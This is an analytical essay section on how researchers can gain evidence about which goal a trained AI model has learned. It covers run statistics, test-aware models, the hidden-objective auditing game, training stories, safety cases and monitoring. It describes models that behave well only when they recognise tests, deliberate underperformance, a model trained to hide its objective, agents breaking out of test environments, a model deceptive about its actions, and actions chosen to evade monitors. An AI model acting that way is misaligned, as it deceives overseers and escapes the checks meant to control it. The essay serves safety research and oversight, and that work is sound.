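Researchers need far fewer training runs to show that a bias has a large effect than to show that it has a moderate one. If all five models trained with the bias learn the intended goal and all five trained without it learn the proxy, chance alone would produce this split about once in 252 cases. To reliably detect a rise from 60 to 80 per cent in the share of models that learn the intended goal, researchers would need about 80 runs with the bias and 80 without it.

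These limits assume that the runs are independent. In the experiment with five pretrained copies of BERT, reliance on gender stereotypes differed systematically from one copy to another. The 100 fine-tuned models therefore count more like five runs than 100 for a failure that originates in pretraining. Five runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent.

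Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, cannot repeat a full training run 60 times, so they train once and use the result. Sixty successes with a small model put an upper limit on the failure rate for that model and training method. Applying the limit to a frontier model requires assuming that the bias works the same way at both scales. Even then, the chance that the single large run had gone wrong could be nearly 1 in 20.

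Developers can test the finished model thousands of times, but the results don't show what another training run would have produced. If the model handles 3,000 randomly chosen real tasks without a failure, it probably fails on fewer than 0.1 per cent of such tasks. This estimate applies only to tasks like those in the sample, and at a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000 failures daily.

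Success with one model may not carry over to its successor either. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The newer model was more often deceptive about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

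### When good behaviour does not reveal the goal

All these calculations assume that researchers can tell which goal a model has learned. With CoinRun, they could move the coin and watch what the model did. But a model that recognises tests may behave well in them whatever its goal. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) compares the problem to *King Lear*, in which the king divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters say they love him, and the daughters know he is judging them.

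Suppose a model with a proxy goal recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in half of the rest. It passes each test with probability 0.995, so it passes 100 in a row about 61 per cent of the time. A model with the intended goal would pass every time, so 100 passes favour the intended goal by only about 1.7 to 1. A thousand passes would favour it by about 150 to 1, provided that the model recognises each test independently. If all the tests share a cue that identifies them as tests, the model could recognise and pass every one, and then no number of passes would be evidence for the intended goal.

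Capability tests have the same weakness. Anthropic has sketched safety arguments for a hypothetical model. The model's developers cannot rule out that it deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous capabilities, or that it could undermine monitoring.

Researchers can make tests harder to recognise, but they may also want evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour, such as evidence from its training data or internal activity.

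### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an investigation can work by building a model whose objective they knew and asking other researchers to find it. They count a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones outside training.

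Researchers continued the pretraining of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 strange preferences of these reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded Claude for satisfying 47 of these preferences and trained it not to reveal why it did so.

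This training fits at least two goals: performing the 47 rewarded behaviours, or doing whatever reward models like. The remaining five preferences distinguished these goals. The model began to satisfy those preferences too, although no training example had rewarded this. It also sometimes acted on new preferences that it had just read about in a news article.

Although the goal was undesirable, this experiment meets several of the requirements. The researchers specified the goal, trained on data that left it ambiguous, held back the test cases, and got similar results with three different choices of the five held-back preferences. Versions trained without the invented documents showed much less of the behaviour, but that comparison does not isolate a bias, because those versions had no way to learn what the held-back preferences were.

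Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The times in the table are how long a team took to find the documents about reward models.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 | yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data | 10 | yes |
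| 4 | Conversation with the model only | more than 70 | no |

A sparse autoencoder separates a network's internal activity into many features, which researchers interpret by looking at the text that activates each one most strongly. The first team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and found an active feature that responded to text about reward models' preferences. The third team gave the model the opening words of a supposed private note and let it continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models, which gave the team a term to search for.

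All three teams with full access succeeded, which is encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence the true success rate could be as low as 37 per cent. At that rate, an audit that found nothing would reduce the odds of a hidden objective by only a little over a third. The teams also investigated the same model, so their results are weak evidence about other kinds of objective.

The task was unrealistically easy in one respect, because about one in 10,000 documents in the pretraining data supplied to the teams described the reward models' preferences outright. After the game, Marks and colleagues found that they could locate these documents without access to the model, using an ordinary search for text similar in meaning to the first team's sentence. The search usually failed to find actual examples of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate, and sparse autoencoders did better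 at this. The task may have been too hard in another respect, because the researchers had trained the model not to reveal its objective.

Even a correctly interpreted feature does not show what goal a model has. The model could represent reward models without having the goal of scoring highly with them, as with the channels that tracked cheese in the maze network. The researchers strengthened and weakened the features to test whether they affected behaviour. The features about reward models had large effects, but strengthening them made some of the preferred behaviours less likely, which the researchers could not yet explain.

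A goal may also arise from many training examples without any document describing it. The researchers warn that several of their techniques may work less well in that case, and there might be no feature that a person would recognise as the goal.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a public version of the model with the hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and used several training methods to implant the behaviours and stop the models from confessing. Auditors can use these models to measure how often a technique succeeds, though success at finding deliberately implanted behaviours may not predict success at finding goals that nobody planned.

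Auditing one finished model does not explain why training produced it. Researchers could train many models with and without a change to the bias, then have auditors examine them without knowing which is which. This controlled comparison could help explain why training produced the models it did.

### Training stories

Evan Hubinger proposed a way to organise such evidence in a 2021 post, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* He asks developers to write a training story with two parts. The training goal describes the kind of model they want, including roughly how it should work inside. The training rationale explains why their training method should produce that kind of model.

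For CoinRun, the training goal might be a policy that locates the coin and steers towards it. If the developers' only rationale for expecting this policy is that reaching the coin earns the reward, it applies equally well to an agent that runs to the wall. They could notice this gap before training. They might then add levels with the coin elsewhere, or give evidence that their architecture and optimiser favour a policy that seeks the coin.

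Some rationales rely on a nudge, meaning a feature of training that makes the desired kind of model more likely but doesn't ensure it. In one of Hubinger's examples, reproduced in *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story*, the developers use transparency tools to check that a nudge is enough, and stop training if they find that the model has begun to optimise for goals of its own.

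A training story is the most direct use of evidence about inductive bias. For every rival goal that fits the training data, the developers need a reason to expect the model to learn the intended goal instead, and that reason should come from experiments that meet the requirements above. The story covers only the rivals they think of, but it commits them to a prediction about how the model works, so an audit can prove them wrong even if the model behaves well.

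### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

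Unlike a training story, a safety case does not have to include a claim about the model's goal. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would not cause one even though it could, and that credible AI advisers judge the system safe. Only the last two depend on what some AI system is trying to do.

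OpenAI proposed using safety cases during training after several incidents in which its agents broke out of their test environments. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

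The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. For alignment, they include checking training data by hand and with AI agents, and penalising models that exploit their test environments. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further work, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

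*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI would review these arguments. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Research and safety leaders then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. After a serious incident, researchers are to investigate the cause by removing parts of the training or resampling.

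This proposal's argument for containment needs almost no evidence about how inductive bias affects the model's goals, though it does need assurance that the model has not hidden its capabilities. The argument for cleaning up training data needs much more evidence about inductive bias, because developers would have to show that a model trained without rewarded exploits learns to do tasks as intended in general, rather than to avoid only the exploits that the reviewers had found. The experiments after an incident could provide some of this evidence, because they change one part of a large model's training and observe the result. But they start from a known failure, so they cannot show how often the same method would have produced a different goal.

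By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI's current practice therefore depends little on knowing which goal a model's biases favour.

### Whether broad data and good monitoring are enough

One could argue that developers do not need to understand these biases, because few proxies will fit training data that are broad enough, and monitoring can catch the remaining failures.

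Good evidence supports the first half of this view. Disambiguating examples removed most of the problem in CoinRun and all of it in the question-formation experiments. The guarantee for minimax regret training also needs no assumption about bias.

Monitoring can also compensate for an imperfect model. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor stops 99 per cent of the harmful ones, so ten get through each day. An inductive bias that cut harmful actions tenfold would reduce this to one, but so would a monitor that stopped 99.9 per cent. Developers can test and improve a monitor now, while nobody can yet predict from an architecture what goal a frontier model will learn.

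The reply is that both safeguards depend on how models generalize. Broad data rule out a proxy only if it conflicts with the intended goal in some training situation. They can't rule out scheming, so whether training produces a schemer still depends on the learner's bias.

The calculation for the monitor also assumes that it misses harmful actions at random. But a model that pursues a proxy may repeat a kind of action that the monitor fails to recognise, or choose actions because they will escape notice. The monitor is often a trained model with its own proxies. Cheating is also much easier to catch when the monitored model includes its intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Training can affect whether it does, which is one reason OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning.

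Containment has limits too. Singh (2026) reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October without internet access, and that METR and Redwood Research later reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack in July that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

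The argument for broad data and monitoring is strong when a monitor can recognise failures and people can reverse them, because developers can correct a failure and add it to the training data without knowing why the model learned the proxy. The argument is much weaker for a model that could detect gaps in its oversight, or for an action that nobody could undo. The first failure may then come too late to serve as a training example that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, so developers would need evidence about the model's goal beforehand.
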